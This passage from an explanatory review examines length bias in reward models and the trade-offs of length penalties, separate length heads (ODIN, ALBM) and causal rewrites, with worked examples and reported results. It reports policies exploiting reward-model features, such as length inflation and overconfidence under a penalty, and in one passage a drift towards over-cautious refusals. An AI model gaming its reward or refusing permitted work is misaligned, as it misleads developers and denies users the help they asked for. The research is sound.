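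A developer can match the raters' preference for length with the existing correction. Huang and colleagues show that multiplying the fitted curve by a constant smoothly adjusts the correction's strength. In the 55% and 65% example, a constant of about 0.68 would remove 0.42 and leave 0.20. The developer needs to estimate how much length itself affects raters' choices. The observed 58% in HH isn't such an estimate, because it mixes a taste for length with a taste for content. The developer would have to show raters some pairs that differ by known amounts of padding and others that differ by known amounts of relevant detail, then fit a curve to each set of choices.

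Aiming at zero also risks overshooting. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied the calibration method to two reward models and tested them on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Easy pairs, the better answer is longer and more heavily formatted, while in its Hard pairs the worse answer is. Calibration lowered the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy pairs and raised it from 49.8% to 80.1% on Hard pairs. The correction had replaced a bias towards longer, more formatted answers with a bias against them, while overall accuracy stayed at about 71%. On the other reward model, the same procedure made the two accuracies nearly equal, at 69.5% on Easy pairs and 67.0% on Hard pairs.

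One possible reason is that corrections of this kind usually target zero correlation across answers pooled from many prompts, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another*. Policy training and answer selection compare answers to the same prompt, where length and score can be related quite differently. For instance, complicated questions may call for long answers and get low scores, which hides a strong effect of length among the answers to each question.

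### Reward models that penalise length

Fein and colleagues set a narrower target than zero correlation. They want length not to affect the reward when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never makes a wrong answer win. To test five reward models, they generated three kinds of answer to school maths problems: correct answers averaging 171 words, wrong answers averaging 184, and wordier versions of the correct answers averaging 477. A reward model that meets the target should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the shorter or the wordier version.

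An older reward model based on DeBERTa showed the familiar bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was the long one. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias, and chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can create a bias against it.

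The penalty does not necessarily carry over to other tasks. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, tended to give longer answers higher scores on the broader benchmark RewardBench2, with a correlation of 0.267. Some of this correlation may be justified, if longer answers there are better. A developer who looked only at the correlation would reduce the reward for length further, which could worsen the fault on maths problems.

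To correct the reward model, the researchers average its internal representations of wordy correct answers and of concise correct answers, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that encodes wordiness. They then remove that direction from each answer's representation before the reward model computes its score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model, but lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 by 0.8 points. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

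This target fits the measurement view, since the task makes correctness the quality to measure. The other views would rarely disagree on a maths problem, because hardly anyone prefers a wrong answer for being brief. They might disagree about how to score two correct answers. Most of the Prolific raters preferred the unpadded version, so deferring to people like them would justify scoring a padded correct answer somewhat below a concise one. By that standard, the newer reward models are wrong only when they penalise padding more than raters would, as they surely do when they score a short incorrect answer above a padded correct one.

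Fein and colleagues applied a similar standard to expressed confidence. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The test used known answers instead of raters' judgments, so it doesn't show how much of this bias towards confidence came from raters. A developer who holds the measurement view can act on the result, but one who defers to raters would first have to ask them to judge the same pairs.

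### Choosing how far to edit

The most recent method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026), edits only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies the internal representation of an answer by a list of weights to produce the score. It finds directions in the representation that vary with length and six other features, including confidence and hedging. Each edit reduces the weights along one feature's direction. For each new dataset, the method ranks the features by how much they affect the scores and applies the edits for the highest-ranked ones.

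Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. But Liu and colleagues had kept only pairs in which people chose the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100% on that test. The gain therefore shows that the edits reduced the models' preference for longer answers, but not whether they reduced it to the raters' level or below it.

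The strength of each edit doesn't depend on the raters' length effect either. The method uses the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. This limits the damage from overcorrection, but the resulting edit can still be larger than the one that would match the raters.

In policy training, the edits mostly kept answers near their original length. Qwen3-4B averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on one unedited reward model, and 285 after training on the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated answer quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the unedited reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edited reward model brought the average down from 301 words to 291, below where it had started, and quality was almost the same as with the unedited version. A language model is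 an imperfect substitute for raters here, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three earlier models used as judges also departed from people's preferences on length.

The Chatbot Arena data could provide a better way to decide how far to take the edit. The full collection also includes pairs in which people chose the longer answer. A developer could keep these along with the pairs in which people chose the shorter one, and tune the edit until the reward model's average predicted probability for the longer answer matched the share of people who chose it. Doing this separately for padding and for useful detail would prevent an error on one from being offset by an opposite error on the other.

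## When is a length penalty justified?

*ODIN* writes the usual length penalty as:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · L(y)

Here L(y) is the number of tokens in answer y, and α is the penalty per token, which the developer chooses. Suppose the reward model scores a 300-token answer at 2.0 and a 200-token answer to the same prompt at 1.6. A penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens lowers the scores to 0.5 and 0.6. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy favours the longer answer by about 55 to 1 without the penalty, and the shorter answer by about 2.7 to 1 with it.

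Whether this reversal is an improvement depends on what the extra 100 tokens contain. Suppose the user asked how to clean a bathroom. If the extra tokens restate the question and repeat the advice, the longer answer scored higher because of padding, and the penalty rightly removes that advantage. If they warn the user not to mix bleach with ammonia, the shorter answer is worse, and the penalty trains the policy to omit the warning. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the token count.

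### Two reasons for the same charge

A developer can have two different reasons for applying the same length penalty. One is that length has no value of its own, so any reward for length alone is an error that the penalty corrects. The other is that longer answers take more time to read and cost more to compute. Raters' choices may reflect neither, since the developer pays them to read and they never see the computing bill.

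A length penalty can be justified by the customer's time, even if neither the rater nor the reward model made a mistake. Joan may be right that the background is interesting, and the reward model may be right about how much she likes it, but the background may still not be worth 20 seconds of a customer's time.

A length penalty can correct a reward model's excess length effect or put a price on computing, and developers should adjust the two for different reasons. A developer with a better reward model that has no excess length effect should drop the correction but keep the price. If computing becomes cheaper, the developer should lower the price and leave the correction unchanged. The price always lowers the reward for longer responses, but the correction can raise it if the reward model penalises length more than it should.

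The length penalty should equal the part of the reward model's length effect that the developer's standard doesn't justify. In the earlier example, that is 0.62 per 100 tokens for a developer who gives length no value, and 0.42 for one who defers to the raters and keeps their own effect of 0.20. Estimating either figure requires pairs of responses with equal content. An easier method is to remove the correlation between reward and length by setting the penalty to their covariance divided by the variance of length, but that penalty also includes the value of any extra content in longer responses.

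The penalty needed to cancel the correlation between reward and length also changes during training. Singhal and colleagues had based the penalty on the standard deviation of the reward. *ODIN* used a hand-tuned constant instead, arguing that the covariance between reward and length also matters and can keep changing as the policy changes. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1.0 and lengths have one of 100 tokens. At a correlation of 0.6, the penalty needed is 0.6 per 100 tokens. If the correlation later falls to 0.2 and the standard deviations stay the same, keeping the penalty at 0.6 makes the policy write shorter answers than the correction calls for.

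Some developers correct for length while training the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) assumes that each reward is the sum of a quality component and a constant times length, and adds the length term to the training loss so that the model mainly learns quality. The flattening curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted casts doubt on the assumption that the effect of length is linear.

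A linear penalty is better when the aim is to account for users' reading time, because the hundredth extra token takes about as long to read as the first. A hundred tokens is roughly 75 English words, or about 20 seconds of reading. To convert that time into units of reward, the developer has to find out what users would give up to save it. If a useful point is worth 1.0 and users would forgo one to save 40 seconds, the penalty is 0.5 per 100 tokens. This calculation doesn't use the reward model's length effect.

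For a visible answer, the reader's time usually costs more than the computing. If computing costs $10 per million tokens and a reader's time is worth $15 an hour, 100 tokens cost a tenth of a cent to produce and about eight cents to read. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer and the user never sees adds only computing cost and waiting time.

A length penalty can also count reading time twice. Most of the Prolific raters rejected padded answers, perhaps partly because padding wasted their time. If the reward model has learned that dislike, adding a penalty for reading time penalises padding again. A developer can avoid this by asking raters to ignore reading time and accounting for it only in the penalty.

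### Constant charges in training

Responses can grow much longer during training when nothing restrains their length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Average response length on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the rewards to discourage length ended at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so improvement didn't require the extra tokens. However, a language model judges that benchmark, and its verdicts may differ from users'.

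*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports similar growth in a model that reasons before it answers. Without a length penalty, the visible answers quickly grew longer while the reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, the answers and reasoning grew together, and the answers were shorter.

These results support some control over length, but they don't show how large a penalty should be. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) had little success finding a good size. It applied the penalty when a reward model compared two of the policy's answers and labelled one as better. Of the three penalties it tried (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per token), 0.001 shortened answers most, but the overall reduction was small and performance got worse. With that penalty, an answer that is 100 tokens longer loses the "better" label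 only if its score leads by less than 0.1. A penalty inside the loss for direct preference optimisation reduced average length only from 1,709 to 1,613.

Experiments on reasoning models show the harm a length penalty can do more clearly, because a program checks the answers and rater preferences play no part. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which a correct answer earns 1 minus a penalty per token and a wrong answer earns 0. At 0.0001 per token, a correct solution of 1,000 tokens earns 0.9. If a hard problem needs 12,000 tokens, a correct solution earns −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer. Developers therefore keep the penalty small, but the paper reports that adding one naively often still degrades performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty.

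Arora and Zanette's version, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests, compares each correct answer's length with that of other correct answers to the same problem. It measures how many standard deviations the answer is from their average length, converts that to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the strength of the penalty, and subtracts the result from a reward of 1. At a strength of 0.5, an answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.87 and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.63, whether the average is 400 tokens or 4,000. Answers to hard problems are therefore no longer penalized more merely for needing more steps. This is odd if the penalty is meant to reflect the cost of producing tokens, since a token costs as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. The penalty makes more sense as a guess about how many tokens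 a problem needs.

A length penalty can also stop being useful partway through training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that, under two penalties, the correlation between length and correctness was negative at first, so shorter answers were more often correct and cutting length helped. The correlation then weakened, and continued pressure moved the policy from removing redundant reasoning to thinking too little. Larger penalties shortened answers faster, but they also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Someone willing to trade some accuracy for shorter answers would still have reason to reject that extra loss, because a smaller penalty would have achieved the same length with less of it.

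### A shorter but more confident policy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for harmful effects of a length penalty on things other than length and general ability. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. These penalties are not comparable with the 0.5 used above, because each reward model has its own scale. They ran training four times at each penalty level, with different random seeds, for 600 steps per run, and capped answers at 256 tokens.

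The researchers tested each trained policy on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the table, discrimination is the probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 would mean that stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

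| | Before training | No charge | Charge of 4 | Charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Expressed confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also answered open questions wrongly more often and became more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. A sycophancy test, in which the user questions the policy's first answer, showed no significant effect.

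Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when suppressing one feature the reward model favours pushes the policy towards another. In their explanation, a model that is unsure often writes more because it adds qualifications and alternatives. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues also found. Under a length penalty, dropping a hedge therefore raises the reward in two ways, by making the answer shorter and by making it sound more confident.

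The experiment only partly supports this account. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change, and they did not measure refusals. The harm might simply be overcorrection, with a small rise in confidence.

The higher penalty was also severe for the problem it addressed. Training without a penalty had added 12 tokens to the average answer. A penalty of 4 more than reversed that increase, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were within the range of chance, although four runs may have been too few to detect them. A penalty of 8 made answers 22 tokens shorter than they were originally. Because Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed penalties instead of estimating the reward model's length effect, their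 result shows what an aggressive penalty can do to one small model, but it is weaker evidence about a penalty based on such an estimate.

Even if the length penalty is meant to account for readers' time, the larger penalty looks like a bad trade. It saved 34 tokens per answer, or about seven seconds of reading, but led to 15 fewer correct answers in every 100. If those figures applied to the same questions (the researchers measured length on other prompts), readers would save about 45 seconds for each additional wrong answer.

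Other penalties may cause problems other than overconfidence. Miao and colleagues (2025), whose work Lamparth and colleagues discuss, used a similar penalty on three other models and found that the policies drifted towards over-cautious refusals late in training. A developer watching for overconfidence would have missed this drift.

### Why tests on fixed answers miss the difference

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the trained policy's answers improved by the true standard of quality, and whether training shifted any other spurious feature, meaning one that has no bearing on quality. A correction succeeds if quality rises and no other spurious feature shifts. If quality rises but another spurious feature shifts, the success is "contaminated". If another spurious feature shifts and quality does not rise, the result is bias substitution. If quality falls and no other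 spurious feature shifts, the result is overcorrection. A correction can also have no effect, or change class when a developer estimates it from different data.

Most tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed set of answers, and no such test can separate these outcomes. A simplified case shows why. Describe each answer by its length, its confidence and its quality, all in standard deviations. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of the three, with weight a on length. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, removing the length term changes the trained policy's averages as follows:

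change in confidence = −ρ · a/β

change in quality = −σ · a/β

Here ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, and σ is the correlation between length and quality. With a = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the ratio a/β is 1. Four starting policies then give four outcomes:

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
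| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In bias substitution, the starting policy's longer answers are less confident and better than its shorter ones. While the reward model favoured length, training therefore kept confidence lower and quality higher as a side effect, and removing the length term removes both effects.

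The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in all four cases. Every score a developer computes from those answers is therefore the same too, and would be even if the developer knew the true quality of each answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove their general result with a construction of this kind. The result covers accuracy on RewardBench and similar benchmarks, however many answers or features a developer adds to them.

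Tests that only rank answers also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves all the score gaps, every ranking stays the same, but the policy trains as though β had doubled.

The researchers also prove that a developer can identify the outcome with better evidence, by training one policy with the correction and one without, then comparing their average quality and their average on every spurious feature. In practice, they recommend using at least two different starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in each.

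One way to test a correction that has lowered quality is to repeat it at partial strength. If some weaker version does better than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction was removing something of value, which for a length penalty means needed content. The GRPO experiment tried only one intermediate penalty, and accuracy under it was no better than with no penalty.

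### Published fixes under the same scrutiny

To see whether the problem affects real methods, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two fixes for length: Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and Fein and colleagues' edit to the reward model's internal representations. For each prompt, a small model wrote 64 answers, and each of five reward models picked the best one with and without the fix.

On the general requests in AlpacaEval, the fitted curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But the choice is between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones. On maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the accuracy of one fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

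The fitted curve had little effect on the quality of the chosen answers. On AlpacaEval, its choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons against the uncorrected choices, and the results were significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two. Fein and colleagues' edit did better. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for every reward model on those prompts, and its choices won more than half the comparisons for four of the five models, but only 46.2% for the fifth. The researchers used the fitted curve at its default strength, so tuning might have improved its results.

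They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training. Five showed a loss of quality in some setting, two of them only in the re-test. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The other 13 did not measure or isolate the effect on a trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, although hedges are among the first things a length penalty is likely to remove.

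One of the five was Park and colleagues' (2024) length penalty for direct preference optimisation. In one summarisation setting, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

Every fix risks replacing one bias with another, including fixes that don't change the reward formula. Raters told to ignore length may rely more on tone. Raters given help with fact-checking may favour answers whose claims are easy to look up, and giving experts' ratings more weight may train the reward model to favour the technical vocabulary they prefer. A reward model can still reward formatting and confidence after its length score is removed. Nobody has shown that these shifts are common, but a developer can check for them by training one policy on the old signal and another on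 the new one, then comparing their answers.

### Who decides which features are spurious?

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. The developer therefore needs a standard of quality before classifying any correction, and the views of rater preferences differ on what that standard is.

The GRPO experiment uses TriviaQA accuracy as the standard and treats confidence as spurious, which suits the measurement view when the task is to answer correctly. If raters' choices are the standard instead, and raters like a confident tone for its own sake, then confidence is part of quality and a rise in it is not substitution. Whether the run succeeded or overcorrected would then depend on whether raters like the new answers more or less than the old ones, which the experiment did not measure. Lamparth and colleagues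 acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully identify either the true standard or the list of spurious features. They also note that length can carry several things at once, such as information and signs of uncertainty, so classifying it as either spurious or not is approximate.

They argue that this matters less than it seems, because anyone who sets out to remove a feature's influence has already declared it spurious. That is true when a length penalty is meant as a correction, but a developer can also penalize length to save reading time while agreeing that the extra detail is worth having. The true standard then has to include reading time, and a penalty that lowers accuracy slightly may still succeed if it saves enough of it.

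### What each view concludes

On the measurement view, the correction in the example is the full 0.62 per 100 tokens, provided that the task gives no credit for length when content is equal. The bleach warning would be part of the quality that the task defines, so a penalty large enough to remove it is itself a measurement error. This view is compatible with penalizing length to reduce cost, but it doesn't support doing so. Ratings measure how good an answer is, and the developer needs a separate reason to trade quality against cost.

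The actual-preference view justifies correcting only the 0.42 that reward learning added. A penalty for reading time is easier to defend if raters stand in for users, because the time lost is the users', not the raters'. But the size of the penalty has to be based on users' own choices, such as how often they ask for a shorter version. A user like Joan, who enjoys the reading, may place almost no value on saving time. Computing cost is a weaker reason to change her answer if the developer could charge her for it openly.

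On the informed-preference view, a correction may also remove the part of the raters' length effect that comes from false beliefs. If half of the raters' 0.20 would disappear once people like Maya learned that length is not a sign of care, the penalty rises from 0.42 to 0.52. The other half stays because it reflects tastes like Joan's. An informed person would consider reading time, so a developer who has already told raters about the user's situation should not add a separate penalty for it.

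The role-standard view gives the strongest support for a length penalty, since a good assistant doesn't waste people's time. It also gives the strongest reason against a constant penalty, because a good assistant is brief with someone who wants a bus timetable and thorough with someone who has asked for a full explanation of a diagnosis. A penalty that fits the role would be smaller for requests that need longer answers, as Arora and Zanette's is for hard problems, and zero for length that the user has asked for.

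## What do separate length and quality scores assume?

A length penalty leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts from its score. A developer can instead train the reward model to produce separate scores for length and quality, then train the policy on only the quality score. *ODIN* reports that an early version of this approach, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), used a small reward model to learn the bias and a larger one to learn the true reward.

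*Loose lips sink ships* argues that the correlation between reward and length "contradicts human intent" because length alone should not determine how helpful or harmless an answer is. Few people would disagree with that reason, but the right correlation may still not be zero, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two scores from one set of choices

*ODIN* computes both scores in one model. The model has two heads, or lists of final weights, where an ordinary reward model has one. Both heads use the same internal representation of an answer, and *ODIN* trains them together with a three-part loss.

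The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores. Suppose a 400-token answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.9 for length, and a 150-token answer to the same prompt gets 1.0 and 0.3. The sums are 1.7 and 1.3, so the model predicts that 60% of raters will choose the long answer. This loss can't determine how the model divides a score between the heads, because moving part of the score from one head to the other leaves the sum unchanged.

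The correlation loss settles the division. For each batch of training answers, it is:

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

Length here is the number of tokens. The lowest possible value is −1, which requires a length score that rises exactly in step with the token count and a quality score that has no correlation with it. The orthogonality loss penalises any overlap between the two heads' weights, so that the heads draw on different directions in the representation. A quality head with all its weights at zero would avoid both penalties without learning anything, so the method normalises the weights to rule that out.

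The developer discards the length head before training the policy. In the example, this changes the long answer's lead of 0.4 into a deficit of 0.2. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy now favours the short answer by about 7 to 1, whereas it would have favoured the long one by about 55 to 1 with the length head included.

Only the length score can be checked, against the token count. Nobody labels quality directly, so the "quality" score is whatever helps predict raters' choices without tracking length. That can include expressed confidence, as well as the exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and bold type that Shinoda and colleagues count as separate biases.

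### How well the quality score predicts raters

*ODIN* trained both kinds of reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The table shows how often each model agreed with raters on new pairs.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
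| Raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The quality score lost only 0.9 points of accuracy overall, and its correlation with length was close to zero (−0.03). *ODIN* takes this as evidence that the score makes better use of an answer's content.

However, the *ODIN* quality score still favoured long answers. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and that the *ODIN* quality score did so in about 73%. Like the fitted length curve, the correlation loss pools answers to different prompts, so it can be low even when the score favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

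The researchers also compared *ODIN* with a length penalty on an ordinary reward model. They trained many policies with each method and measured how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to the starting policy's. For answers of a given average length, the penalty raised this rate, but *ODIN* raised it more, under both training algorithms they tried. They ran fewer experiments with the penalty because they had limited computing power.

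Eight college students then compared answers from policies of similar average length, using guidelines that included brevity among the criteria. They preferred the *ODIN* policies at all three lengths tested, from about 220 to 265 tokens. In one example the researchers selected, the policies were prompted to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The *ODIN* policy replied in 18 tokens that this is incorrect and the sum is 8. A policy trained with a length penalty made the same correction in 69 tokens, mostly a reminder about basic maths and an offer of further help.

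Matching the policies on length was sensible because judges may favour longer or shorter answers. But the comparison therefore shows only which method gives better answers at 220 or 265 tokens, not which length is better for users.

### What decorrelation removes

Longer answers often contain more. Suppose that the useful content of an answer correlates 0.6 with its length. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages:

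content = 0.6 × length + 0.8 × remainder

The remainder is the part of content that length doesn't predict. Squaring the two coefficients shows that length accounts for 36% of the variance in content and the remainder for 64%. A score uncorrelated with length can capture at most that 64%. Better training can't raise this limit, because it depends only on the correlation between content and length.

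Correcting for length wrongly penalizes answers that are long because they contain more useful content. Suppose one answer has length +1 and content +0.5, and another has length −1 and content −0.2. After subtracting 0.6 times the length, the first scores −0.1 and the second +0.4, so the policy learns to prefer the answer with less useful content.

The length score has the opposite problem, since it absorbs more than a taste for length. If raters value content one for one and also give a bonus of 0.5 for length itself, their ratings follow:

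content + 0.5 × length = 1.1 × length + 0.8 × remainder

The two heads would split this into 1.1 × length and 0.8 × remainder. A developer who discards the length score to remove a bonus of 0.5 therefore removes 1.1. The developer can't tell from the heads how much of the 1.1 was content and how much was bonus, because every combination that adds up to 1.1 predicts the same choices.

These figures apply to a score that is uncorrelated with length among the answers the policy chooses between. The *ODIN* quality score still favoured longer answers to the same prompt, so it probably reflected more of their content than the example suggests, and more of any preference for length itself.

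### Letting the prompt set the weight

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that methods like *ODIN* lose accuracy because they treat length the same way for every question. They suggest that someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" usually wants a fuller answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one.

Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps both scores and adds a third head that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight for the length score:

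reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

Training adjusts the weight along with everything else to predict raters' choices. The researchers compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and their own version of *ODIN*, using WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They then trained a policy on each reward model, starting from a policy whose answers averaged 198 in length. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

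| | Ordinary | *ODIN* | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Disagreement where raters chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Disagreement where raters chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Average length of the policy's answers | 261 | 206 | 228 |
| Policy's wins, ties and losses | – | 28%, 41%, 31% | 37%, 35%, 28% |

ALBM's policy produced shorter answers than the ordinary policy and won more comparisons than it lost. *ODIN*'s policy lost slightly more than it won. It lost more often on questions from pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer (26% wins, 40% losses) and won more often on the rest (30% wins, 22% losses).

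The paper calls the first group of pairs "length-sensitive" and the second "length-neutral", and describes these as kinds of question. But according to the appendix, a pair's group depends on which answer the raters chose. A pair is length-neutral if the chosen answer was shorter and length-sensitive otherwise. Two pairs about garlic could therefore be in different groups, and a question would be labeled "length-sensitive" if a hurried rater picked a padded answer.

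Bu and colleagues count each disagreement with raters as a failure, which assumes that the raters were right. If some raters chose padded answers because they mistook padding for care, a reward model that scored those answers correctly would have a higher failure rate. The failure rates measure how well each reward model reproduces raters' choices, but they can't show whether *ODIN* was wrong to depart from them. The policy comparisons depend less on raters' choices, though GPT-4o may itself be biased toward longer answers.

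Even at reproducing raters' choices, ALBM had mixed results in further tests. It agreed with raters more often than *ODIN* in all of them, but less often than the ordinary reward model on technical questions from Stack Exchange (59.1% against 60.7%) and on WebGPT when built on Llama-3-8B (63.3% against 64.5%) or Vicuna-13B (62.9% against 63.3%). It did better than the ordinary model on dialogues drawn from Anthropic's HH data (65.1% against 63.4%).

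Another test supports the idea that the right weight varies by subject. The researchers lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the others, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed. Across four question categories, including baking and legal advice, ALBM's sensitivity to length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than *ODIN*'s did.

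The prompt is still a limited guide to what a particular reader wants. If Joan and a customer in a shop type the same question, ALBM uses the same weight for both, based on what raters tended to choose for similar questions.

### Pairs that hold content fixed

*ODIN* and ALBM learn from ordinary comparisons, in which length and content usually vary together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, try to vary them one at a time. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for instance by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. Others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details.

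The researchers set aside the human labels and had a reward model score the original pairs and the rewrites. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B higher once a rewrite has cut A to B's length without changing A's content. The researchers take such a reversal as a sign that length drove the original ranking. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the ranking, and 47% of pairs met this criterion.

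For these pairs, they created new training labels that rank B above the shortened A. They also ranked A above a version with worse content but the same length, so that the reward model would learn to score content when length didn't differ.

This is a better way to split the 1.1 in the earlier example, because rewriting can change length without changing content. It depends on the rewrites preserving content, which a trained classifier checked. It also relies on the reward model to compare B with the shortened A, since no rater did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the original label in such a case "does not reflect a true preference", but their evidence shows only that the reward model's preference changed with length. The rater's preference might not have changed.

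Their rules also define bias in advance. If two answers have the same content, choosing the longer one counts as length bias, whatever the reason. But some readers follow an argument more easily when it moves slowly and repeats its main point. They could still prefer the longer answer after full reflection, and the method would train the reward model against that preference.

The corrected reward model favoured length much less. On pairs where people had chosen a much shorter answer, it agreed with them 49.3% of the time, compared with 24.9% before correction and 46.3% for a version of *ODIN* that the researchers built on the same small model. Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs and about the same on RewardBench, where all three models scored between 48% and 51%.

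It is therefore surprising that the correction improved the policy so much. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, the policy trained on the corrected reward model won 37.2% of comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat. The policy trained on the uncorrected reward model won 19.0%, and the *ODIN* version won 12.2%. The original *ODIN* policies outperformed their baselines, so the low win rate here may be due more to the small model or the reimplementation than to separate scores.

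*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps a single score and adds a causal regularisation term when training the reward model. It reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. It also ranks 50 answers to each prompt by reward and calculates the average length at each rank. This check can reveal a preference for longer answers to the same prompt, which *ODIN*'s pooled correlation missed.

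Sometimes the prompt asks for a certain length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues found in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow explicit length instructions. They train a reward model to distinguish people's preferences about an answer's meaning from the length the prompt asks for, and use the same approach to train policies directly. If a user asks for 500 words, a 100-word answer is worse on any of the four views, and a score that ignored length entirely could not reflect that.

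### Discarding a score is choosing a weight

Separating the scores is a measurement, which a developer can do well or badly. Discarding one of them is a value judgment about what answers should be like. This is easier to see when the reward is written with an explicit weight w:

reward = quality score + w × length score

Setting w = 1 keeps the original sum, and setting w = 0 drops the length score, as *ODIN* does. A negative w works much like a length penalty. ALBM lets w vary with the prompt. In the example with the 400-token and 150-token answers, the long answer's lead is −0.2 + 0.6w, so it scores higher whenever w is above one third.

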